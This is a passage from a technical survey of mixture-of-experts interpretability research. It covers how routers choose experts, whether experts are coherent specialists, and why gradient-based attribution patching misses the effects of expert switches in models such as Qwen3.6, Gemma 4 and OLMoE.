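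They then average over tokens, counting only positive contributions:

$$S_{if} = \mathbb{E}\big[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \in T(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[c_{if}^{+} \mid i \notin T(x)\big], \qquad c_{if}^{+} = \max(c_{if}, 0)$$

The subtraction favours features that support the expert mainly on tokens where the router selects it. Each feature can belong to only one expert, preferably the one where $S_{if}$ is highest, and each expert keeps its top 45 features.

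Lasy and colleagues compared this gradient ranking with two simpler ones. One uses the difference in a feature's average activation between tokens that do and don't go to the expert, and the other uses the cosine similarity between the feature's decoder vector and the expert's router vector. In all five gpt-oss-20b layers tested, classifiers restricted to the top-ranked features did best with the gradient ranking. The gradient ranking therefore finds predictive features, but testing its causal estimate directly would still require removing features from the model and checking whether the choice of experts changes as expected.

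### Writing and scoring the descriptions

For each of an expert's 45 features, Lasy and colleagues collect two groups of passages in which the feature is active. The router selects the expert in only one group. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads the passages for all 45 features and writes a single description of when the router selects the expert. Comparing the groups helps it identify what besides the feature affects the router's choice. If a feature for opening brackets is active in code and in prose, but the router selects the expert only in code, the description should mention code.

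The description of one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

To score a description, another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reads 15 passages in which the router selects the expert at least once and 85 in which it never does. The tokens routed to the expert are highlighted in the first group, and random tokens are highlighted in the second. GPT-5.6 Luna rates from 0 to 4 how well any highlighted token fits the description in context, and a rating of 2 or more counts as a match. The explanation score is the F1 of these judgments, which would be 0.26 if every passage were called a match.

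The average explanation score is 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for a list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens. On OLMoE it is 0.60, compared with 0.34. The improvement on gpt-oss-20b is about 65%. (An earlier abstract of *RouterInterp* gives 57%.)

Some of the improvement comes from having a language model write the description. Given only whole passages that activate the expert, a language model scores 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, and it does equally well from a list of frequent token pairs. Descriptions based on passages are too broad, with 81% recall but only 30% precision. Those based on token pairs are narrower, with 59% recall and 39% precision. Grouping the passages by feature gives 64% recall and 47% precision.

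So even with the features, more than half of the claimed matches are wrong. The test is also easier than predicting the selection token by token. If selections were independent, an expert selected for one token in eight would be missing from a 32-token passage only about 1% of the time, so passages where it is never selected are likely to be unusually different from the text it normally processes. The language model does seem to be a reasonable judge, though. In a small check with 150 passages, it agreed with human raters 86% of the time, while the human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

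### Splitting a router score among earlier layers

A dictionary placed directly at the router's input would remove the need to estimate contributions to router scores from gradients, because the scores are linear in that input. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, use this linearity to split each score among the earlier parts of the model.

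Before normalisation, the residual stream at layer $\ell$ is the sum of the token embedding $t$, the attention outputs $a^{c}$ up to and including that layer, and the MoE outputs $y^{c}$ of earlier layers. With $\rho$ for the normalisation's divisor and $\theta$ for its learned scale, the score of expert $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\tilde w_i \cdot t + \sum_{c \le \ell} \tilde w_i \cdot a^{c} + \sum_{c < \ell} \tilde w_i \cdot y^{c}\Big), \qquad \tilde w_i = \theta \odot w_i$$

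Each term is one part's contribution. An MoE output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, so its term can be split by expert. Without a shared expert or an extra normalisation of the output, expert $j$ in an earlier layer contributes $g_j\,(\tilde w_i \cdot E_j)/\rho$. A feature with decoder vector $d_f$ at the same site would contribute $z_f\,(\tilde w_i \cdot d_f)/\rho$.

Removing a part would change $\rho$, but $\rho$ is the same for every expert. As long as the router adds no separate bias for each expert, changing $\rho$ multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order. Holding $\rho$ fixed therefore doesn't affect which experts the router selects, but it does affect their gate weights.

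A part can contribute a lot to every score without influencing the selection. Suppose three experts have scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2. If an earlier layer contributed 1.0 to each, removing it would leave the order unchanged. If it instead contributed 1.0, 0.2 and 0.1, removing it would leave scores of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.1, and the first expert would fall to last place. Li and colleagues therefore measure influence by the variance of a part's contributions across experts. This variance is only a rough guide to selection, because it also counts differences between experts that have no chance of reaching the top k.

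They applied the method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B, using short passages of web text. The token embedding strongly influences routing in the first two MoE layers, and its influence then falls quickly. After the first few layers, MoE outputs usually influence later routing more than attention outputs do. In OLMoE, attention mainly affects the router in the same layer, and the SAEs in *RouterInterp* miss this contribution.

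A few experts influence routing much more than the rest. In OLMoE, with layers counted from zero, expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4 influence routing most strongly around layer 6, and again around layer 10. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 92 in layer 2 influences routing all the way to the end of the model. Earlier researchers had singled out several of these experts for their extremely large outputs, though not every expert with large outputs has this influence.

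Li and colleagues removed expert 9's contribution from the router scores in layers 5, 10 and 15 of OLMoE. This changed the ranking of the top eight experts far more than removing the contribution of any other expert in the same layer as expert 9. When they instead set expert 9's entire output to zero, the influence of layer 4 disappeared too. They conclude that expert 9 activates expert 14, and that both are needed for the strong effect on later layers. Splitting a router score into contributions would not have revealed this chain, because the split counts only the direct contribution of each part.

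They also report that attention tends to promote experts locally and inhibit them at longer distances, based on average positive and negative contributions. These averages are weak evidence about which experts are selected, because a negative contribution shared equally by all experts doesn't inhibit any of them relative to the others.

### How closely the router matches its experts

The split shows what supports an expert on one token, but not why its router vector points in a particular direction. Ahrac and colleagues attribute the direction to training, during which a router vector and its expert's input weights accumulate updates from the same tokens. If so, a selected expert should respond more strongly to a token than unselected experts do.

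They tested this by running every expert, selected or not, on the same tokens and measuring the size of the gate and up readings, the two values that each expert neuron multiplies together. The table gives the average difference between selected and unselected experts, in standard deviations.

| Model | Gate reading | Up reading |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | +0.292 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.166 | −0.014 |
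| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | +0.281 |

Only OLMoE shows a clear difference for both. How well routers match experts therefore varies between models, and a high router score is not a reliable sign that every part of the expert will respond strongly.

Another experiment suggests that much of routing depends on similarity to past inputs. Ahrac and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters. In one, they replaced each learned router vector with a running average of the inputs its expert had received. Each token then went to the experts whose averages it most resembled, with an adjustment to spread tokens evenly across experts. Perplexity on the training text was only 2.6% higher than with a learned router (15.40 against 15.01).

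Training methods can also make router vectors more similar. Many models add a load-balancing loss, which penalises the router for overusing some experts. This loss changes every router vector on every token, including the vectors of unselected experts. In two otherwise matched models, the average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.57–0.63 with the loss and 0.13–0.32 with a different balancing method. Ahrac and colleagues infer that the loss leaves the router less information for telling experts apart. But a component shared by all router vectors adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the selection. The selection depends on the size of the differences between the vectors, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

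### Are experts coherent specialists?

Researchers have long disagreed about what experts specialise in. Lasy and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses, and experts are selective under both. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that each expert handles one coherent field, such as medicine. The superposed specialisation hypothesis is that each expert handles a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated topics.

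The router can send unrelated topics to the same expert. Each expert has only one router vector, but that vector can point partly towards many features. If $n$ feature directions are at right angles, the direction midway between them has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each. That is 0.71 for two features and 0.30 for eleven, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in OLMoE's residual stream.

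Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might favour such mixtures. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert's weights with little interference, as in ordinary superposition. Second, load balancing may contribute, because if a batch of training text covers few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts to keep them all in use. The second reason is weak for OLMoE unless training balances the load over smaller portions of a batch, because a full batch contains about 4 million tokens and presumably covers many topics.

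Their main evidence comes from the 20 most predictive features of each expert. They had a language model explain each feature, converted the explanations into vectors that represent their meaning, and sorted these into about 50 clusters. A typical expert's features fall into 10.8 clusters in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. If each expert had a single topic, the number would be 1. For 20 features assigned at random to 50 equal clusters, it would be

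$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The result rules out the strictest form of domain specialisation, but with 50 clusters, an expert on programming could reasonably occupy several. The count also doesn't distinguish an expert with a main theme from one without. It is 11 if ten of an expert's 20 features share a cluster and the other ten are each alone, but also if the features form nine pairs and two singles. The clusters are also unlikely to be equal in size, which would bring the chance level below 16.6 and closer to the observed values.

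Assigning each feature to only one expert could make the experts' feature sets look more mixed than they really are. OLMoE's router selects eight experts for each token, so a feature for legal citations may support several of them but be assigned to only one. The other experts' sets are then filled with other features.

Two further results in *RouterInterp* are compatible with either hypothesis. Predictions for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b improve from 0.28 with one feature per token to 0.79 with 128 features. This shows that routing depends on many features, but those features could all concern the same topic. Lasy and colleagues also found that most experts receive text from sources such as GitHub and the medical database PubMed roughly in proportion to how common it is. This is evidence against experts that specialize in entire fields, but an expert that specializes in commas would show the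 same pattern and still be coherent.

Zhuo et al. and Herbst et al. conclude instead that experts specialise in narrow subfields or tasks. The three studies measure different things.

| | Lasy and colleagues | Zhuo and colleagues | Herbst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they explain | When the router selects the expert | Which output features the expert mainly supplies | Where the expert's weighted output is largest |
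| Main models | OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B-A3B | OLMoE, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Layers | Layer 15 (OLMoE) and layer 20 (gpt-oss-20b) for the clusters | Layer 30 for the labels | 8 in OLMoE, 3 in each of the others |
| Evidence per expert | 20 features | Up to 2,000 features | 20 passages |
| Form of the result | Number of clusters | Label of up to nine words | One-sentence label |

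The most important difference is probably between selection and contribution. The router may select an expert on many kinds of text, but the expert may contribute much on only a few. Lasy and colleagues count every selected expert, however little it contributes, while Zhuo and colleagues' dominance graph keeps only experts that contribute a substantial share.

A description of where an expert has its largest effect is evidently a poor description of when the router selects it. In Lasy and colleagues' test, Herbst and colleagues' labelling method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, 19% of the experts got labels so narrow that they scored zero. The choice of model can't explain the poor result on OLMoE, because Herbst and colleagues also studied that model.

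Their own scores, mostly above 0.8, look much better partly because half of their test passages were matches. A judge that accepts 80% of matching passages and 20% of the others would have an F1 of 0.80 on a balanced test but only 0.55 on one where 15% of passages match. By the same arithmetic, the average explanation score of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b corresponds to about 0.72 on a balanced test.

Zhuo and colleagues' method also gives more weight to topics that the dictionary splits into many features, because it counts every feature in an expert's set equally. A dictionary with a million features may have thousands for Java and only a few for line breaks, even if more of the tokens routed to the expert are line breaks. In *RouterInterp*, the score $S_{if}$ is an average over tokens, so it favours features that are active often. An expert that looks like a Java specialist by Zhuo and colleagues'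 method could therefore look like a mix of topics in *RouterInterp*.

The number of experts may also matter. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, so it can divide its work more finely than gpt-oss-20b, which has 32. This would fit Herbst and colleagues' finding that labels work best in the model that runs the smallest share of its experts. But OLMoE has twice as many experts as gpt-oss-20b and nearly the same number of clusters per expert.

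Herbst and colleagues also use a measure that needs no written labels. They sort OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters and compare the words an expert promotes with those its whole layer promotes. In late layers, the difference is much larger with 5,000 narrow clusters than with 10 broad ones, which they take as evidence of narrow specialisation. However, splitting clusters into smaller ones can never reduce this kind of difference, so we should expect some increase even for a broad specialist. The measure also can't show whether the words an expert promotes are related, since an expert that promoted only words about two unrelated topics, such as tax law and gardening, would get a high score.

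By a rough count, one in eight of the 128 labels from Zhuo and colleagues joins themes with no obvious connection, which is more mixing than their emphasis on subfields suggests. Expert 3 covers Christian theology and role-playing games, expert 39 financial news and weather forecasts, and expert 62 mechanical engineering and plant anatomy. The true share is probably higher, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to use at most nine words per label and to drop the lighter themes if they didn't all fit. Another label joins string manipulation in code with recipes. Lasy and colleagues found a similar pairing in one of their own models, an expert for C and C++ preprocessor directives and for herbs and spices.

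On this evidence, experts are selective, and many have a recognisable main theme in what they contribute, but the router also selects them for other things, and some have several unrelated themes. The strict version of domain specialisation is therefore wrong, but a count of 11 clusters does not show that an expert's topics are mostly unrelated.

None of the three studies measured both selection and contribution on the same experts with the same features, so it is unclear how much of their disagreement comes from the models themselves. Qwen3-30B-A3B would be a good model for testing this. Researchers could use the Qwen-Scope SAEs to find the features that predict selection at layer 30, then compare them with the features each expert dominates in the layer's output. Explaining and clustering both sets the same way, with each feature weighted by how often it is active, would show whether an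 expert like the Java specialist is also selected mainly for Java.

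## Predicting the effect of replacing an expert: Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4

The direct way to find out how the answer would change if another expert had run is to make the replacement and run the model again. Knowing what an expert is selected for, or what it contributes, isn't enough to predict the change. Attribution patching would take less compute, but its gradients leave out any expert switches that the replacement causes in later layers.

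### A switch that the gradient misses

Suppose a layer has two experts and the router selects one. The router renormalises, so the selected expert always has a gate weight of 1. Expert 1 has a router score of 1.0, and expert 2 has a score of 0.9. An earlier feature supplies 0.3 of expert 1's score and affects nothing else. Expert 1 adds 2 to the output difference (the logit difference between two answers), and expert 2 subtracts 1 from it.

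Removing the feature lowers the first score to 0.7. The router then selects expert 2, and the output difference goes from 2 to −1, a change of −3. The gradient through the gate predicts no change, because after a tiny reduction in the first score, expert 1 is still selected with a weight of 1 and the output difference stays at 2.

*Router Drift Control* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for MoE models, derives the general formula. With the selected set held constant and renormalised gate weights, the layer output $y$ responds to the router score $r_j$ at the rate

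$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial r_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\big(E_j(x) - y\big) & \text{if expert } j \text{ is selected} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Raising a selected expert's score moves the layer output towards that expert's output. If only one expert runs, its output $E_j(x)$ equals the layer output $y$, so the gradient is 0. With eight active experts, the gradient correctly gives the effect of shifting weight among the eight, but it is 0 for every unselected expert, however different that expert's output would have been.

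Using different experts can substantially change the probability a model gives a token. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 32 alternative sets of eight experts at the last MoE layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. For tokens to which the alternatives gave an average probability of 50% or less, the router's own choice gave an average of 40.2%, while the best set for each token gave 60.6%. The best set is only known in hindsight, and the gradient at the router's own choice contains no information about the experts the router left out.

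The gate weight of 1 makes the toy example extreme, but the problem would remain without it. If the gate weight were the plain softmax probability, the gradient would predict a change of −0.15, while the true change would be −1.6.

A switch has a smaller effect when eight experts are active. The eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have equal scores at the point where they switch places, so the new expert gets the same gate weight $g$ as the one it replaces. The layer output therefore jumps by $g\,(E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{old}})$. Zhuo and colleagues found that the smallest of the eight gate weights averages 0.074 at layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

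Switches are easy to cause, though. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured the gap between the lowest selected router score and the highest unselected one in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The median gap ranged from 0.047 to 0.078 across models and texts. In 62–79% of routing decisions, the gap was smaller than the 0.1 in the toy example. A token passes through a router in every MoE layer, so even a small change early in the network has many chances to cause a switch.

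### A smooth part and a sum of jumps

Let $f(t)$ be the output measure when the activation has moved a fraction $t$ of the way from its original value to its replacement. The true effect of the replacement is $f(1) - f(0)$, and attribution patching estimates it as $f'(0)$, the slope at the start.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the curvature at the start:

$$f(1) - f(0) \approx f'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)$$

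One more backward pass, which differentiates the gradient along the path, gives the second derivative. For larger changes, they divide the path into K equal steps (K here counts steps, not experts) and apply the same formula at the start of each one:

$$f(1) - f(0) \approx \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \left[\frac{f'(j/K)}{K} + \frac{f''(j/K)}{2K^2}\right]$$

This works well on dense models. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. For the five attention heads with the largest effects, the relative error was 19.8% with attribution patching, 8.4% with one second-order step and 3.5% with five steps. If the third derivative is at most $M$ in absolute value, the error with $K$ steps is at most $M/(6K^2)$, so going from five steps to 20 makes this bound 16 times smaller.

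The bound requires a smooth $f$, and top-k routing breaks that condition. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an MoE layer is smooth as long as the set of selected experts stays the same, and can jump where a selected and an unselected expert tie. It also proves that a randomly drifting input almost surely reaches a tie between two experts before it reaches a tie among three or more, so a typical switch replaces only one expert.

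In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu and colleagues work out what this does to the estimates. Suppose that experts switch $n$ times along the path, and that $f$ is smooth between switches, with bounded first and second derivatives. Write $\delta_i$ for the jump at the $i$-th switch, which is the value of $f$ just after the switch minus the value just before it. The true effect is then the sum of the jumps plus the integral of the slope:

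$$f(1) - f(0) = (\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_n) + \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. Between one switch and the next, $f$ is smooth, so its change over that stretch equals the integral of its slope. The same is true from 0 to the first switch and from the last switch to 1.
2. Adding up the stretches gives the integral over the whole path.
3. The only changes left out are those at the switches themselves. Adding them gives the total change.

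As $K$ grows, the first-derivative terms in the multistep formula converge to the integral. The second-derivative terms converge to zero, because their sum is at most $B/(2K)$ in size when $|f''|$ never exceeds $B$. The estimate therefore converges to the integral, and its error converges to the sum of the jumps.

In the toy example, the router switches when a third of the feature is gone and the first score has fallen to 0.9. At that point, the output difference $f$ jumps from 2 to −1, a change of −3. The slope is 0 on both sides of the jump, so the estimate is 0 however many samples are used. Recomputing the routing at every sample doesn't help, because it gives the correct slope for the new expert after the switch but still misses the jump.

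The decomposition doesn't say how large the jumps are in practice. Two experts may have similar outputs, or several jumps may cancel out.

### Integrated gradients on OLMoE

Integrated gradients, an older method, uses the same integral. It moves the input from a blank baseline to the real prompt and divides the integral of the gradient among the input tokens. If the output changes smoothly along the way, the tokens' shares add up to the total change in the output.

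Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, checked whether they do in OLMoE, using 60 questions and a baseline in which every embedding was zero. Under natural routing, where the routers chose experts again at every step, the median discrepancy was 56% of the change in output with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the expert sets to those selected on the real prompt and let only the gate weights vary, the discrepancy fell steadily as the number of steps grew, from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200.

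Expert switches therefore seem to be the largest cause of the discrepancy, but the 17% measured with fixed expert sets is still large. Other errors could contribute, because the path starts from embeddings that no text produces and the model ran in a low-precision number format. Pilot runs on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Mixtral gave similar results, and the discrepancy also stayed well above zero with fixed expert sets.

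The attributions were still useful for ranking tokens. Under natural routing, Nguyen removed input tokens in order of attributed importance and compared the result with removing them in random order. The attributed order did better for 91% of the output tokens tested.

### Replacing experts in two large models

Xu and colleagues tested gradient estimates on a more direct question: how the model's preference between two answers changes when one expert replaces another. They used Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. According to *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Qwen3.6 has 40 layers, each with 256 routed experts, eight of them active, and a shared expert whose output is multiplied by its own learned gate. Xu and colleagues replaced only routed experts.

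Both models received the same 158 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three collections of difficult questions on many subjects. The output measure is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the incorrect answer that ranked highest in the original run. Every run uses the same incorrect answer for this comparison, and the measure is meaningful even when the model answers incorrectly.

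The experimenters replace experts only at the last position of the prompt, in one, two or three of three chosen layers. Counting from zero, these are layers 27, 31 and 35 in Qwen3.6 and layers 17, 21 and 25 in Gemma 4. The removed expert has the highest, fourth-highest or eighth-highest router score on that token. Its replacement is among the 16 highest-scoring unselected experts, and the model recomputes the gate weights for the new set. Other layers route freely, but the chosen layers always use the sets the experimenters assign. A replacement in layer 27 of Qwen3.6 therefore can't cause a switch in layer 31 or 35, so there are probably fewer switches than there would be in an unrestricted model.

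Replacing an expert is an all-or-nothing change, so it has no derivative of its own. To create one, Xu and colleagues blend the outputs of the old and new expert sets:

$$y(t) = (1-t)\,y_{\text{old}} + t\,y_{\text{new}}$$

At $t = 0$ the model runs as usual, and at $t = 1$ the replacement is complete. All the estimates above apply to this path.

On the MMLU-Pro questions with Qwen3.6, always predicting no change gives an average error of 0.1223 logits. The first-order estimate lowers this to 0.0676, and adding curvature and using five steps lowers it only slightly further, to 0.0626.

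### Holding the later experts fixed

To test whether expert switches were responsible, Xu and colleagues took 24 of the questions and ran 32 combined replacements on each, 16 in two layers and 16 in three. They ran each combination twice in the real model. In the first run, all the layers outside the three chosen ones routed naturally. In the second, those other layers kept their original expert sets, but their gate weights and everything else could still change.

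| | Qwen3.6, natural routing | Qwen3.6, fixed expert sets | Gemma 4, natural routing | Gemma 4, fixed expert sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the measured effect (logits) | 0.1078 | 0.0983 | 0.4007 | 0.3718 |
| Average error of the five-step estimate (logits) | 0.0553 | 0.00025 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |
| Share of the five largest effects identified | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

Fixing the expert sets made the error about 220 times smaller on Qwen3.6 and 88 times smaller on Gemma 4, and reduced it on every question. The effects kept 91% and 93% of their average size, so the error didn't shrink merely because the effects were smaller.

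Finer sampling under natural routing barely reduced the error, as the decomposition predicts. On eight combinations per question, increasing the number of steps from five to 20 lowered the error from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on Qwen3.6 and from 0.11515 to 0.11344 on Gemma 4.

The expert set changed in at least one later layer in 91.5% of the combined replacements in Qwen3.6 and 83.5% in Gemma 4. On average, it changed in 3.18 layers in Qwen3.6 and 2.27 in Gemma 4, out of at most ten later layers where it could change.

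Individual effects can change a lot while their average size stays the same, so the 7–9% drop in average size without switches doesn't mean that switches account for only 7–9% of the effects. Suppose two replacements have effects of 0.10 and −0.10 under natural routing and 0.02 and −0.16 with fixed expert sets. The average size falls only from 0.10 to 0.09, although the effects change by 0.08 and 0.06.

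Something similar happened in the experiment. The natural and fixed effects of the same combination differed on average by 0.0583 in Qwen3.6, more than half the average size of an effect, and by 0.1233 in Gemma 4, nearly a third of the average size. These differences are close to the errors of the five-step estimate under natural routing, 0.0553 and 0.1215, so that estimate seems to miss nearly all of what the switches add.

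### An accurate answer to a different question

Fixing the expert sets changes the quantity that the gradient is used to predict, but does not improve the gradient itself. Without switches, the output has no jumps along the path, so the sum of jumps in the decomposition is zero and the multistep method works as it does on a dense model.

In the toy example, the gradient gives 0. This is exactly the feature's effect on the output while expert 1 keeps running, but it is off by 3 as a prediction of what the model would do without the feature. As Nguyen argues, an attribution score has no definite meaning until the analyst says what stays fixed.

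Whether to hold the choice of experts fixed depends on the purpose. To explain how the experts that ran on a prompt produced the answer, it makes sense to keep those experts. An attribution graph with frozen gates also keeps their gate weights fixed. To predict how an edit would affect a model in use, researchers have to let the routers select experts again, as they would in practice. The same choice arises when researchers patch a single expert's contribution.

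Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that removing or editing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates. This could be true with fixed expert sets but false under natural routing, if the edit also caused later layers to switch experts and those switches changed many other features. A test should therefore report results under both conditions.

### Predicting the switches

Xu and colleagues also propose a way to answer the natural-routing question without running each replacement. They add an estimate of the switches' effect to the second-order estimate:

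1. They run the unmodified prompt once and record every router's scores and the outputs of the candidate experts, including those that the router did not select.
2. They compute how a small addition to the residual stream at each layer would change the router scores in later layers and the final output difference.
3. For a given replacement, they multiply the change in gate weights by the recorded expert outputs. This gives the change in the layer's output, from which the derivatives of step 2 predict the shift in later router scores.
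4. At the next router, they add the shift to the recorded scores and apply the model's own selection rule. If a new expert comes in, its recorded output replaces that of the expert that drops out. This changes the predicted scores of the routers after it, so they repeat the step layer by layer.
5. They do the whole calculation twice, once with natural routing and once with fixed expert sets, and add the difference to the second-order estimate.

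With $S_{\text{nat}}$ and $S_{\text{fix}}$ for the two results of step 5, the prediction is

$$f'(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0) + S_{\text{nat}} - S_{\text{fix}}$$

The derivatives in step 2 already include the smooth response of the gate weights, so counting the full change in weights at each router would count that response twice. Let $z$ be a router's recorded scores, $d$ their predicted shift, $g$ the function that turns scores into gate weights, and $L$ its derivative at $z$. The calculation uses only the part of the change that the derivative misses:

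$$r = g(z + d) - g(z) - L\,d$$

In the toy example, $z = (1.0,\ 0.9)$ and $d = (-0.3,\ 0)$. The gate weights go from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the derivative is 0, so $r = (-1,\ 1)$. With natural routing, multiplying $r$ by the experts' contributions of 2 and −1 and summing gives −2 − 1 = −3. With fixed expert sets, the result is 0. The correction is therefore −3, which is the amount the gradient left out.

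In a real model the correction is approximate, because it uses expert outputs from the original run and the replacement changes the inputs that later experts receive. Gemma 4 normalises the routed sum, so Xu and colleagues also recompute the divisor for each new expert set from the dot products between the recorded outputs. They fit nothing to measured effects, so the same formula applies to every question.

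The table gives average errors in logits for 13 replacements per question, nine single and four combined.

| | First-order | Second-order | Five-step | With correction | Reduction from five-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, MMLU-Pro | 0.0676 | 0.0629 | 0.0626 | 0.0250 | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.6, SuperGPQA | 0.0557 | 0.0521 | 0.0500 | 0.0185 | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.6, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.0357 | 0.0334 | 0.0327 | 0.0125 | 61.7% |
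| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.1478 | 0.1209 | 0.1144 | 0.0602 | 47.4% |
| Gemma 4, SuperGPQA | 0.0975 | 0.0790 | 0.0722 | 0.0412 | 43.0% |
| Gemma 4, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.1031 | 0.0836 | 0.0653 | 0.0507 | 22.4% |

The correction had its smallest and least certain gain on Humanity's Last Exam with Gemma 4. It reduced the error by 0.0146 logits, with a standard error of 0.0094, and did better on 36 of the 50 questions. Going from one second-order step to five helps more there than anywhere else in the table, which suggests that smooth curvature causes a larger part of the error. The correction does not reduce that part because it builds on the one-step estimate.

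Better estimates also help find the replacements with the largest effects. On the 24 questions with 32 combinations each, Xu and colleagues used each method to pick the five combinations with the largest predicted effects. On Qwen3.6, the corrected estimate found 79.2% of the true top five, compared with 63.3% for the five-step estimate. On Gemma 4, it found 83.3%, compared with 78.3%, a gain of 5.0 points with a standard error of 4.5. Picking at random would find 15.6% on average.

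The corrected estimate also did better than adding up the measured effects of the single replacements in each combination. The sum found 69.2% on Qwen3.6 and 76.7% on Gemma 4. It includes the switches that each replacement causes alone, but not the ones that two replacements can cause only together, by pushing a router past a tie.

For the combined replacements, the corrected estimate is still off by 0.0304 logits on Qwen3.6 (28% of the average size of an effect) and 0.0717 logits on Gemma 4 (18%).

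### Cost, scope and numerical precision

For now, it is better to measure these effects by running the replacements than to predict them. On Qwen3.6, running all 32 combinations for one question took 2.33 seconds. The correction took 67.3 seconds of preparation for each question and another 44.3 seconds for the second-order estimates, about 48 times as long in total. On Gemma 4, the correction took 38 times as long as running the replacements.

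Testing more combinations on the same prompt would not reverse this, because the second-order estimate alone takes 19 times as long as a direct run on Qwen3.6 and five times as long on Gemma 4. Using only $S_{\text{nat}}$ would avoid that step. The preparation takes as long as about 900 direct runs on Qwen3.6, and the three layers allow 117,648 different replacements, so a full search might then be faster than running each replacement directly. But this shortcut is less reliable. Compared with the five-step estimate, it found more of the top five combinations on Qwen3.6 (71.7%) but considerably fewer on Gemma 4 (65.0%).

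Direct runs that take little compute could instead help correct the gradient estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measure a small sample of effects exactly and shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On single prompts, this lowered the error by up to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. They tested only dense models, where the errors on a prompt often have the same sign. Jumps from expert switches can go in either direction, so a single shift may work less well on MoE models.

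The results cover only replacements at the last position of a prompt, and only their effect on the next token. A change at an earlier position could also affect the routers at every later position through attention. More routers could then switch experts, and gradient estimates might be even less accurate.

The correction reduced error much more at higher numerical precision. The main results come from 32-bit arithmetic, but language models usually run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two to three significant digits. In earlier bfloat16 runs on the MMLU-Pro questions, the correction lowered the five-step error by only 6% on Qwen3.6 (from 0.1281 to 0.1199) and 14% on Gemma 4 (from 0.1631 to 0.1396), compared with 60% and 47% at 32 bits.

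Part of the reason may be that rounding makes the measured effects less exact. In the dense models that Felicio studied, output logits in bfloat16 could only take values 0.0625 to 0.25 apart. If the same is true of Qwen3.6, rounding is about as large as a typical effect, and no predictor could do well.

Rounding can also change which experts run. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared two programs that run the same MoE model with slightly different arithmetic. The programs sometimes selected different experts for the same token, and large differences in their output scores were more common when this happened in more layers. In bfloat16, some of the expert switches after a replacement may therefore come from rounding when router scores are nearly tied, which a calculation based on exact scores can't predict. Running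 the model in bfloat16 but computing the final logits in 32 bits would help separate the two problems.

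## Patching single experts in factual recall: Qwen3 and Mixtral

Xu and colleagues changed which experts run. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) left that selection alone and copied one expert's output from one run into another, to test whether a recalled fact depends on a single expert. They ran every patch instead of estimating its effect from gradients, so their results don't have the errors of such estimates.

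### Restoring a fact one expert at a time

The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset of short prompts that stop just before the answer. Each prompt has a true answer and a false one, such as "Virginia" and "Milan" for "Virginia State Route 33 is located in". The output measure $\Delta$ is the logit of the true answer minus the logit of the false one.

Lu and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "Virginia State Route 33", to disrupt the model's recall of the fact. They kept facts where both answers are single tokens, $\Delta$ is at least 1 without noise, and the noise lowers $\Delta$ by at least 0.5, which left 256 facts for each model. They used half to choose a layer and an expert and the other half to test the choice.

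The first patch restores a whole layer. Lu and colleagues save the MoE layer's output at the last token of the clean prompt and put it into the noised run. The rescue is the resulting gain:

$$\text{rescue} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{noised}}$$

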